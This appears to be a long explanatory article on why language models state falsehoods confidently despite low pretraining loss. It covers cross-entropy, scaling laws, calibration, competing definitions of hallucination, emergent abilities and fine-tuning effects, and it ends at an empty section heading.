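# Why language models make confident errors despite low pretraining loss

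## What pretraining loss measures and what counts as a confident error

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of it. Developers first train the network on very large amounts of text, in a stage called pretraining, and track its progress with the loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve. The loss has become very low over successive generations of models. Yet assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are built on pretrained models, still state falsehoods as fact and get some easy-looking reasoning problems wrong. Researchers disagree about how to reconcile these errors with the low loss. The disagreement is partly about what the loss measures and partly about what they mean by a confident error.

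### Tokens, cross-entropy and perplexity

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe generation as a loop. The model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, a sampling rule picks one and adds it to the text, and the loop repeats. The model answers questions in the same way it continues any other text. After "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?", a good model gives "Charles" a high probability and, once "Charles" has been added, does the same for "Darwin".

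Pretraining needs no human labels, because the text supplies the right answer at every position, namely the token that came next. The cost at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The pretraining loss, or cross-entropy, is the average cost over all T positions:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(next token | all earlier tokens)

When the loss uses natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, exp(L). It can be read as the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss, so a lower perplexity means the model assigned the text a higher probability.

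Suppose a model gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.01 to the three tokens that came next in a text. The losses on these tokens are 0.105, 0.223 and 4.605 nats. The mean loss is 1.64 nats and the perplexity is about 5.2, and nearly all of the loss comes from the third token. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) studied English text with small open models, including OLMo 2 1B, which has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. For comparison, a model that spread its probability evenly over that vocabulary would have a loss of 11.5 nats on every token.

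Perplexity depends on how a model cuts text into tokens, so Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing it only between models that cut text the same way. Researchers who compare many models often report the loss per character or per byte instead.

Pretraining loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to each token in the training text, not on whether the text is true. A model that predicts a popular misconception and a correct sentence equally well gets the same loss on both. During training, the model also receives the actual preceding text at every step, regardless of what it predicted earlier. In use, it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. As Jurafsky and Martin note, nothing in this kind of training enforces that the generated text is correct.

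### Why the loss cannot reach zero

Nobody can predict every word of a text, however much they know, because writers have choices. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write the loss as a sum of two parts:

L(q) = H(Y | X) + E[KL(p ‖ q)]

Here X is the context, Y the next token, p the true distribution of next tokens and q the model's. The first term is the irreducible loss, or the entropy of the text, which is the unpredictability that remains even when the true distribution is known exactly. The second is the reducible loss, an average of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and is zero only when the two match. A loss figure shows how far a model falls short only to the extent that the irreducible loss is known.

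Estimates of the floor go back to Claude Shannon, who had people guess the next letter of a passage and arrived at roughly one bit per character of English. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.3-70B over 925 short stories from Reddit and measured 2.56 nats per token, a perplexity of about 13. At three to four characters per token, that is close to Shannon's estimate. Newer models have reached much lower losses on other text. On web pages from August 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the floor at 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. The lowest loss they measured, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, was 0.334 nats per byte, or a little under half a bit. If their central estimate is right, only about 5% of that model's loss is reducible; at the bottom of their range, about 22% is.

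The floor is poorly known. Researchers usually estimate it by fitting a curve to the losses of many models and taking the loss the curve predicts for infinite model size and data. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the best-known of these curves, from DeepMind's Chinchilla project, and got a floor of 1.82 nats per token, compared with 1.69 in the original fit. The choice of curve matters even more. In *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), the Chinchilla formula gives a substantial floor for program code, while another formula, Farseer, gives one near zero. Scheibner and colleagues found that the loss per character of web text keeps falling as models see more context, out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. The loss was higher for poems and did seem to level off. A claim that models have learned nearly everything predictable in text therefore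 depends on an uncertain extrapolation and on the type of text.

A model with very low loss can also be quite uncertain about individual tokens. At four to five characters per token, 0.334 nats per byte is between 1.3 and 1.7 nats per token, about the same as in the three-token example. This is an average over easy and hard tokens. In the data of Scheibner and colleagues, a growing share of tokens becomes almost perfectly predictable as the context lengthens, while a long tail of others still has high loss.

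### From base model to assistant

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions if similar documents tend to do so. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into two stages. In instruction tuning, the model trains on examples of requests with good responses, still using cross-entropy loss. In preference alignment, people compare pairs of responses, and reinforcement learning or a similar method trains the model to produce responses like the ones they preferred. Pretraining loss describes the base model, but an assistant's responses also depend on these later stages.

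It also depends on the sampling rule. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before the rule picks a token. In the textbook's example, the most likely token has a probability of 0.44 at the normal temperature of 1 and 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5. At 0.1 the probability rises to 0.95, so the rule picks that token almost every time, even though its original probability was below one half.

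### Calibration and two senses of confidence

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply this idea from the statistician A. P. Dawid to language models. A model is calibrated at next-token prediction if the tokens it gives a 70% probability occur 70% of the time.

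Base models are nearly calibrated. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated the predictions of 45 public models, the loss fell by less than 0.34%. Post-training can make calibration worse. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and visibly less so afterwards.

A calibrated language model can lack many facts, as long as its probabilities reflect what it lacks. A forecaster who gives the yearly average as the chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. The same is true of a language model that ignores the context and always predicts each token at its overall frequency, an example from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues. For a calibrated model, the reducible loss is exactly the information about the next token that the context contains and the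 model fails to extract.

A model's wording need not reflect those probabilities, so "confidence" has two senses that are easy to confuse. One is the internal probability that the model assigns to an answer. The other is the answer's tone, which depends on whether the model states it flatly or adds "I think" or "I'm not sure". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web post about the 2025 paper, reports that a widely used chatbot, asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. It did much the same when asked for Kalai's birthday. When answers vary like this, it is unlikely that any one of them held most of the probability, even though the chatbot stated each one confidently. Some researchers reserve the word "confabulation" for this pattern, in which *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation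 in Large Language Models* (2026) includes answers that are arbitrary or inconsistent across attempts.

A confident error is a wrong answer stated as fact, whatever probability the model gave it. This definition depends only on what a user can see, so it covers two cases that call for different remedies. A high probability would mean that the model had learned something false, while a low one would mean that the model's uncertainty did not show in its wording.

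### Hallucination and the dispute over its meaning

Confident errors about facts are usually called hallucinations, which OpenAI defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". For example, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked for context or declined to answer.

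Researchers commonly separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. For example, reporting a profit when the article being summarized reported a loss is an intrinsic hallucination, while inventing a dissertation title is an extrinsic one. The two standards can conflict, as when a prompt says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses this example to show that an answer can be factually correct but still contradict the prompt.

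Researchers disagree about how to treat such cases. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose separating hallucination from factuality entirely. They define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its prompt, whether or not it is true. If a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held and answers Tokyo, the answer is false but not a hallucination. A model that describes a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore has hallucinated. The distinction is useful to developers because outdated data call for an update, while invented content needs a different remedy. But applying it requires knowing what the training data contain, which outsiders rarely do, and Bang and colleagues themselves assume that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia.

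Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) try to unify the definitions in the revised version of *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, first proposed in December 2025. They begin with a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A specialist in summarization would call this a hallucination, but a specialist in factual questions would not. Liu and colleagues say that both measure error against a reference world model, a specified account of what is true for the task, but have picked different ones. Their definition requires an evaluator to specify the reference world (a document, a database, a web page, the real world), the part of it that the model can see, and a policy for settling conflicts between sources. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output counts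 as a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

This makes disagreements between tests easier to trace, but hard choices remain, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because open questions about the world have no complete reference. They also want to exclude cases in which a model "may know it is uncertain" but has learned to sound sure anyway, and to count those as errors of incentive. But their formal test covers only the claims in the output, so a false bluff fails it like any other false claim.

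Kalai and colleagues avoid the dispute over definitions in their 2026 paper by reasoning about an abstract set of errors. The rival definitions also largely agree if the training data contain no falsehoods, because the data then cannot support a false statement about the world. OpenAI's broad definition is the most convenient for relating loss to wrong answers, since it can be applied without checking what the training data contain.

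### Reasoning failures

A model can also make a reasoning failure, which is a wrong conclusion even though the prompt and the model's knowledge contain what the answer requires. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, but the word has one. The model receives the word in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K, not as individual letters. Even so, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers), spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly. The spelling is therefore available to a model of this kind, and V3 lacked the procedure of writing it out and counting.

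The line between reasoning errors and hallucinations is not settled. Kalai and colleagues classify the miscount as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the prompt, and the survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) treats logical fallacies as a type of hallucination. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a search engine can supply a missing birthday but is little help to a model that draws the wrong conclusion from facts it already has.

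### Five views of the puzzle

The best base models predict text extremely well by the usual measure, yet the assistants built from them still assert falsehoods and miss short inferences. Researchers have offered five explanations. The first, and most optimistic, is that lower loss does improve answers, and today's errors belong to the part of the loss that models have not yet eliminated. The second is that loss is an average over tokens, most of which are easy to predict, so a model can miss the few that carry a fact or a step of reasoning with hardly any effect on the total. Third, learning theorists argue that a model that learns the statistics of text well must produce some false statements, especially about facts that appear only once in its training data. The fourth explanation attributes errors to post-training and to tests, where a guess might earn credit but "I don't know" earns none.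 The fifth is that models follow associations common in their training text instead of the question asked, so they give the familiar answer to a familiar-looking problem even when one detail has changed.

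## The view that lower loss brings better answers, and the tests of it

The optimistic view is that wrong answers will become rarer as training removes more of the reducible loss. This assumes that the loss keeps falling predictably as developers spend more on training, and that answers improve when it falls. The evidence for the first claim is strong. The second also has good support, but only under certain conditions.

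### Scaling laws

The curves that researchers fit to estimate the irreducible loss are scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from the resources that went into training it. Researchers also use them to forecast the loss of larger models. The Chinchilla project popularized the most widely used form:

L(p, d) = e + z/p^i + h/d^k

Here p is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network; d is the number of tokens in the training data; and e is the irreducible loss. The term z/p^i is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and h/d^k is the extra loss from limited data. The constants z and h scale these terms, and the exponents i and k set how fast they shrink as p and d grow.

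The computation that training requires is roughly proportional to p times d, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, derive the best choice. At the optimum, i·z/p^i equals k·h/d^k, and the reducible loss falls as a power of the compute c:

L − e ∝ c^(−ik/(i + k))

If both exponents were 0.4, for example, the power would be −0.2, and halving the reducible loss would take 32 times the compute. Halving it again would take another 32-fold increase. Progress is predictable, but the compute required becomes very large well before the reducible loss gets close to zero.

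Lourie and colleagues also tested how far such forecasts hold by fitting the law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checking it on models of up to 268 million. The result depended heavily on how thoroughly they had searched for good training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. No law was visible when they tried four combinations of settings per model size, but the fit was accurate when they tried 256. Forecasts for much larger models diverged, because independent samples of training runs gave very different values of e. The formula is therefore more reliable for predicting the loss at the next step up in size than for predicting the level at which the loss will stop falling.

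### Models with equal loss tend to score equally

A model's chance of giving a particular answer depends on its loss on that answer. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, write the relation as

p(y | x) = exp(−ℓ(y | x))

where x is the question, y is the correct answer and ℓ is the total loss on the answer's tokens. Pretraining loss, as an average over all the training text, could fall while the loss on a given answer stayed where it was, so only experiments can show whether the two fall together.

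Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. Three had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and the researchers tested copies of these saved about every 43 billion tokens. The other 28 had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. The 12 tests covered six kinds of task in each language: answering factual questions from memory, identifying likely continuations of a situation, understanding written passages, resolving ambiguous pronouns, answering exam questions and solving mathematical word problems.

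When the researchers plotted scores against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly scored about the same if their losses matched. On TriviaQA, the English test of factual recall, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996, where −1 would mean that every drop in loss came with a higher score. To check the result on models they had not trained, Du and colleagues read losses and scores off the published charts for Meta's LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters. Most points again fell on one curve, except those for the largest model early in its training, which scored lower than smaller models at the same loss.

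Scores on eight of the 12 tests improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, the examination questions and the word problems in both languages, every model scored at the level of random guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and scores began to rise only after that. On MMLU, an English examination with four options per question, accuracy stayed near 25% up to that point. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this corpus and tokenizer. More generally, someone who had seen only models with losses above the threshold would have had no reason to expect further training to improve scores on these four tests. Du and colleagues suspect that the four tests are harder than the others.

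A larger study changed one part of the training at a time. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, analyzed over 6,000 saved copies of models and found that loss on one text predicts loss on another through a shifted power law:

L_y ≈ K·(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x is the loss on general text, and L_y is the loss on the correct answers to a test. E_x and E_y are the lowest values of these losses that a model trained on a given corpus can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the model's size, context length or optimizer settings had almost no effect on the curve relating L_x to L_y, and changing the tokenizer or architecture had little effect. Changing the pretraining data shifted the curve substantially.

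In one of their comparisons, changing the training corpus affected test loss more than changing the model's design. The comparison used Llama, which is a transformer like most language models, and Mamba, which processes text by another mechanism. A Llama and a Mamba model, each with about 420 million parameters, were trained on about 8 billion tokens of educational web pages from the FineWeb-Edu corpus. Both had a loss of 2.90 on held-out text from that corpus, and their average losses on the correct answers to five tests were close, at 4.04 for Llama and 3.88 for Mamba. The same Mamba design, trained on a different corpus, the Pile, had an average test loss of 4.70.

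This equation only partly supports the optimistic view. When the pretraining loss reaches its floor, the first term vanishes and the test loss equals E_y, which need not be zero. Some of that remainder is harmless, since a correct answer can have several wordings that share the probability. But some of it may be ignorance that further training on the same corpus would not remove. The equation also describes loss on correct answers, which can fall while the model still gives a wrong option a higher probability than the right one. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that Mamba never beat random guessing on ARC-Challenge, a test of difficult science questions, although its loss there followed the curve just as well.

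Lourie and colleagues use the working assumption that models pretrained on the same data have similar capabilities if their perplexity is equal, whatever their size or architecture. They call this "perplexity-capability correspondence" and recommend checking it. They checked it for two versions of the transformer that place certain layers differently, and both followed the same trend. They also say that changing the pretraining data breaks the correspondence.

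The correspondence is weaker than the claim that lower loss brings better answers. It implies that two models with the same loss will score about the same, but not that a model with lower loss will score higher. Lourie and colleagues describe the relationship as "not always predictable or even monotonic".

### How often the scores improve smoothly

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at the slope and shape of these curves on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They counted a task as predictable if its score was close to a straight-line function of some simple transformation of the loss, such as

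y = a·exp(c·x) + b

where y is the score, x measures how well the model predicts a validation text, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, met this standard.

The other 28 tasks fell into five groups. In inverse scaling, the score gets worse as the loss falls. In nonmonotonic scaling, the score changes direction, as it did on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. On noisy tasks, scores improve overall but differ considerably between models with similar losses. Trendless tasks show no clear relation between loss and score. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed this pattern in another study, by Magnusson and colleagues. In breakthrough scaling, the score stays flat and then climbs steeply, as Du and colleagues found on MMLU.

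These groups differ in how much they count against the optimistic view. Inverse scaling directly contradicts it, since better predictors give worse answers. Breakthrough scaling is compatible with it, because answers do improve, though later and more abruptly than a forecaster would expect. Noise and missing trends can come from the experiment itself. BoolQ, for instance, showed no trend because the models in that study covered too narrow a range of losses, and the trend was clearer among the models of Gadre and colleagues, which covered a wider range. The 39% figure is best read as the share of tasks on which a forecast from small models would have worked, not the share on which lower loss helped.

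The same task can even fall into different groups in different studies. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that the two studies shared and found different trends on three of them. CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in the first study but followed a clean scaling law in the second. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices per question.

The same paper shows that the text used to measure the loss can decide which model looks better. Training losses are not comparable between models trained on different corpora, so researchers measure the loss of every model on a shared validation text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two corpora, C4 and RedPajama, using either C4 or computer code as the validation text. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likely continuation of a situation, the two training corpora gave the same curve when the validation text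 was C4, but training on C4 looked much better when it was code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, training on RedPajama looked better when the validation text was C4, and training on C4 looked better when it was code.

The results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues contain a similar reversal. Averaged over five validation texts, the Mamba model trained on the Pile had a lower loss than the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, 3.41 against 3.63, even though it did worse on the tests. But one of the five texts came from the Pile. Without it, the averages are 3.57 and 3.53, so the FineWeb-Edu model has the lower loss. A claim that one model has lower loss than another is therefore incomplete without specifying the text used to measure it.

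### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

Breakthrough scaling is part of a longer dispute about "emergent abilities". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the original 2022 definition by Wei and colleagues, under which an ability is emergent if models perform at chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. The examples included multi-step reasoning, few-shot translation and specialized coding. If such jumps are real, a smooth fall in loss can hide large changes in what a model can do.

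Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their central claim, that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities". They argue that the same models improve smoothly and predictably when scored with continuous metrics.

To see how this can happen, suppose that an answer is ten tokens long, that it earns credit only if all ten are right, and that the model gives each correct token the same probability.

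| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token (nats) | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 90.4% |

The loss falls steadily from the first row. The exact-match score stays close to zero for a while and then rises sharply, although nothing sudden has happened inside the model. A strict threshold makes the jump even sharper. In a worked example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model's underlying score rises slowly with the logarithm of its size, but the test reports only whether that score exceeds a cutoff, so the reported result jumps from 0 to 1 when the score passes it.

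A summary statistic can also conceal a jump, just as exact-match scoring hides real progress in the early rows of the table. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, considers four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% on a task. On the index that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for emergence, this series gets 8.5, below their cutoff, even though the score clearly jumps at the last step. According to the survey, some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet, still show discontinuities when the metric is changed.

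Du and colleagues tested the objection on their own models. They rescored MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, with two continuous measures. One was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. It showed the same threshold as accuracy did. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so that lower is better:

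Brier score = (1/N) Σ Σ (y − ŷ)²

The sums run over the N questions and the options for each. The variable y is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and ŷ is the model's probability for that option. The Brier score also improved past the threshold, but it had already been falling before that, which might suggest smooth progress. Du and colleagues point out that a lower Brier score does not always mean a model is better at the task. On four-option questions, a model that puts all its probability on one random option averages 1.5, and one that gives each option 0.25 gets 0.75, although neither is better than chance at picking the correct option.

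Another reply comes from models that differ only in their random starting point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models on addition and tested them on longer sums. To avoid a threshold, it measured the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which varies continuously. The results still clustered into separate groups across random starts. A jump in the average score may therefore reflect a change in how many training runs learn the procedure, since each run either learns it or misses it.

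The two sides partly agree. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that some discontinuities could be genuine. Their argument explains many reported jumps, but the thresholds on MMLU and C-Eval are good evidence that it does not explain all of them. Exact-match scoring is also often the right standard for someone using an assistant, because a date with one wrong digit is wrong. The table shows that a model can give each correct token a probability of 0.9 and still get most ten-token answers wrong.

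### What happens after further training

The results so far concern base models. Developers make an assistant by fine-tuning a base model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialized dataset. Two models with the same pretraining loss can respond differently to fine-tuning.

In an early test with artificial text, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that models with almost equal loss can perform differently on later tasks. Their models learned to fill in masked words rather than predict the next one. Because the researchers had generated the text from known probabilities, they could calculate the lowest possible loss (3.196 for one dataset) and train models until they nearly reached it. At almost equal loss, models did better on later tasks if training continued after the loss had stopped improving, and larger models did better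 than smaller ones. Models with ordinary training also did better than models that the researchers had trained to have the same loss but perform poorly on other tasks.

Liu and colleagues showed why this is possible with an extreme case, a look-up table that returns the exact probabilities of the missing words and therefore has the lowest possible loss. A simple classifier did worse on later tasks when given the table's probabilities than when given a trained model's internal representations. The loss depends only on the output probabilities, while fine-tuning also draws on how the model represents the text. They also found that the models that did better on later tasks were in flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the parameters increase the loss less.

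In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a practical counterpart in OLMo-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters whose developers released copies from many points in its training. The base model improved on every test as training went on. After instruction tuning, however, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on science questions than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion. Overall, it performed at the level of a copy with half as much pretraining. The researchers call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

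To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models, of 15 to 90 million parameters, and added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained longer. Perplexity after adding noise fell at first, while the gains from pretraining outweighed this growing fragility, and then rose. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. With larger changes to the parameters, perplexity began to rise earlier in pretraining. The researchers did not see the effect in a model with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so it is uncertain whether it matters for the models companies deploy.

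Later work suggests that the number of tokens may not be the main cause. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining because this reduces the loss. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that lowering it also makes models more sensitive to changes in their parameters. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, forgetting of earlier abilities during fine-tuning rose abruptly at the point in pretraining where its developers began to lower the learning rate. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. They also found that fine-tuning with a lower learning rate preserved more of the base model's abilities.

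In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with either a falling or a constant learning rate. The constant rate gave a higher loss than the best falling schedule, by 0.071 in the smaller model and 0.127 in the larger. Despite their higher loss, the models trained at the constant rate scored slightly higher after instruction tuning, by 0.3 and 1.1 points on an average of tests of instruction following, general knowledge and truthfulness.

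Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, can have the same effect. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied it during pretraining in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks. For a billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the usual setting of 0.1 gave the lowest loss, 2.6088. Settings of 0.3 and 1.0 gave losses of 2.6208 and 2.7064, and perplexity at 1.0 was about 10% higher than at 0.1. After fine-tuning, however, the models trained with these higher settings both did noticeably better on reasoning tasks than the model with the lowest loss.

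For a model with 4 billion parameters, the same weight decay gave both the lowest loss and the best results after fine-tuning. Lower loss still tended to go with better results across the study, and Han and colleagues say that for very large models with long training, a much lower loss may outweigh the benefits of easier fine-tuning. None of these recent fine-tuning experiments used a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

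### When both sets of results hold

Some of the findings seem to conflict. Mayilvahanan and colleagues saw no effect from optimizer settings, including two values of weight decay, while Han and colleagues saw a clear one. Du and colleagues found that model size did not matter at equal loss, while Liu and colleagues found in 2022 that it did. The two studies that found no effect tested base models as they were, and the other two trained them further. Two models that assign the same probabilities to every answer will respond alike to a question even if they differ internally, but those differences can appear once fine-tuning changes the parameters. Equal loss is therefore better evidence about two base models than about the assistants developers make from them.

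The size of the difference in loss matters too. In the experiment by Yano and colleagues, two of the billion-parameter models had the same data and architecture and differed only in how the learning rate fell. Before any fine-tuning, their pretraining loss was the same to three decimal places, but their average accuracy differed by 2.5 points. Some of that gap may be chance. But the models Du and colleagues compared differed much more in loss, and a correlation across such a wide range is weak evidence of which of two models with nearly equal loss is better.

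Lower loss is a good guide to better answers when the models share their pretraining data, their losses are measured on the same validation text, and the difference in loss is large. The models also have to have passed any threshold for improvement on the task, and performance on it has to improve as loss falls. If the models are fine-tuned, the fine-tuning has to affect them similarly. Developers can meet these conditions within a single research project. The conditions are harder to meet when comparing one generation of assistants with the next, because the data and the post-training may both have changed. A lower loss for the new base model would then be weak evidence that the new assistant makes fewer errors.

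The newest models may also be approaching the minimum possible loss, a range that these studies hardly cover. In 2022, Liu and colleagues considered it computationally infeasible to bring a model close to the minimum loss on real text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of one current model's loss is reducible, which suggests that this is changing, although the minimum is too uncertain to be sure. Near the minimum, better and worse models differ little in loss.

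These experiments also do not measure whether a model's errors are confident. Most of the tests ask a model to choose among given options, and the rest check whether its answer is correct. Neither gives credit for declining to answer. If a model's accuracy on a factual test rises from 60% to 70%, it fails a quarter fewer questions, but the score does not show whether it expressed any doubt about the remaining 30%.

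## The view that an average over tokens hides errors

Averaging the loss over tokens can hide a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer is 100 tokens long. Ninety-nine are routine wording, and one, perhaps the year of an event, decides whether the answer is right. Two models give these tokens the following probabilities.

| | Each routine token | The decisive token | Loss per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
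| Model A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.109 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.097 |

Model B's loss is 4.09 nats higher than model A's on the decisive token but 0.054 nats lower on each of the others, or 5.35 in total, so its overall loss is lower. But if the sampling rule always picks the most likely token, model A gives the right year and model B gives a wrong one. The problem grows with length. In a 1,000-token answer with the same probabilities for the routine wording, model B would have the lower loss even if it gave the right year a probability of 10⁻²³.

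Model B is also more likely than model A to reproduce the whole answer word for word (about 6 chances in 100,000 versus 2), but users rarely need that. The loss is calculated in the same way for the year and the routine words, even though most of the routine words have acceptable substitutes and the year has none.

The example shows only that such a model is possible. Models that get better at predicting routine text usually get better at facts too, which is why Du and colleagues found such a close correlation between loss and factual recall. But loss can fall without factual recall improving when a change to a model improves its routine predictions but doesn't help it find the decisive information.

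### Long documents

Much of the wording in a long document depends only on the few sentences before it, so long documents are a good place to look for models like B. The LongEval test gives a model a long list of labelled lines, each containing a number, and asks for the number on a particular line. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured perplexity separately on the number in the answer and on the rest of the sentence, using two models and prompts of 2,000 to 28,000 tokens. Perplexity on the number closely tracked accuracy, while perplexity on the rest of the sentence had almost no relation to it. A model can write most of that sentence by following the wording of the question.

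Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues looked for tokens that a model predicts much better from the full document than from a short recent stretch. In a collection of government reports, the full document raised the log-probability of fewer than 10% of tokens by more than 2 nats, which is a more than sevenfold increase in probability. These tokens have little effect on perplexity averaged over all tokens. Across a range of models, that perplexity had a correlation of only −0.11 with scores on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks. A reliable measure would have a correlation close to −1. On two other benchmarks the correlation was slightly positive, so models with lower perplexity tended to score slightly lower.

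Llama 2 is an extreme case because it can handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, yet *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found its perplexity comparable to that of models built for much longer texts. Developers can extend this limit with position interpolation, which rescales the numbers marking each token's position so that a long text fits the range the model was trained on. In an arithmetic task described in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026), this cut the perplexity of Llama-2-7B at 8,192 tokens from over 100 to 4.39, but few of the model's answers were exactly right.

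In a larger experiment, *Cracks in the Foundation* (Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, 2026) trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same 140 billion tokens, then extended each to longer texts with 10 billion more. The models differed in small design choices, mostly in the attention mechanism, which lets a transformer draw on earlier tokens. Their scores on HELMET, a long-document benchmark, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Loss at the end of pretraining explained 29% of the variation in these scores, and loss at the end of the extension explained only 6%. The number of unhelpful design choices a model had, out of four, explained 67%. The models differed greatly in ability on long documents even though their losses were similar.

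Some evidence of the same kind concerns factual accuracy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared an ordinary fine-tuned model with models fine-tuned under differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can affect the result. The private models often produced text with lower perplexity, but the ordinary model scored higher on FactScore, a measure of factual accuracy. Because perplexity was measured on the models' own output rather than on text written by people, the result is good evidence that fluent text can be false but weaker evidence about pretraining loss.

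### Why confident copying implies hidden mistakes

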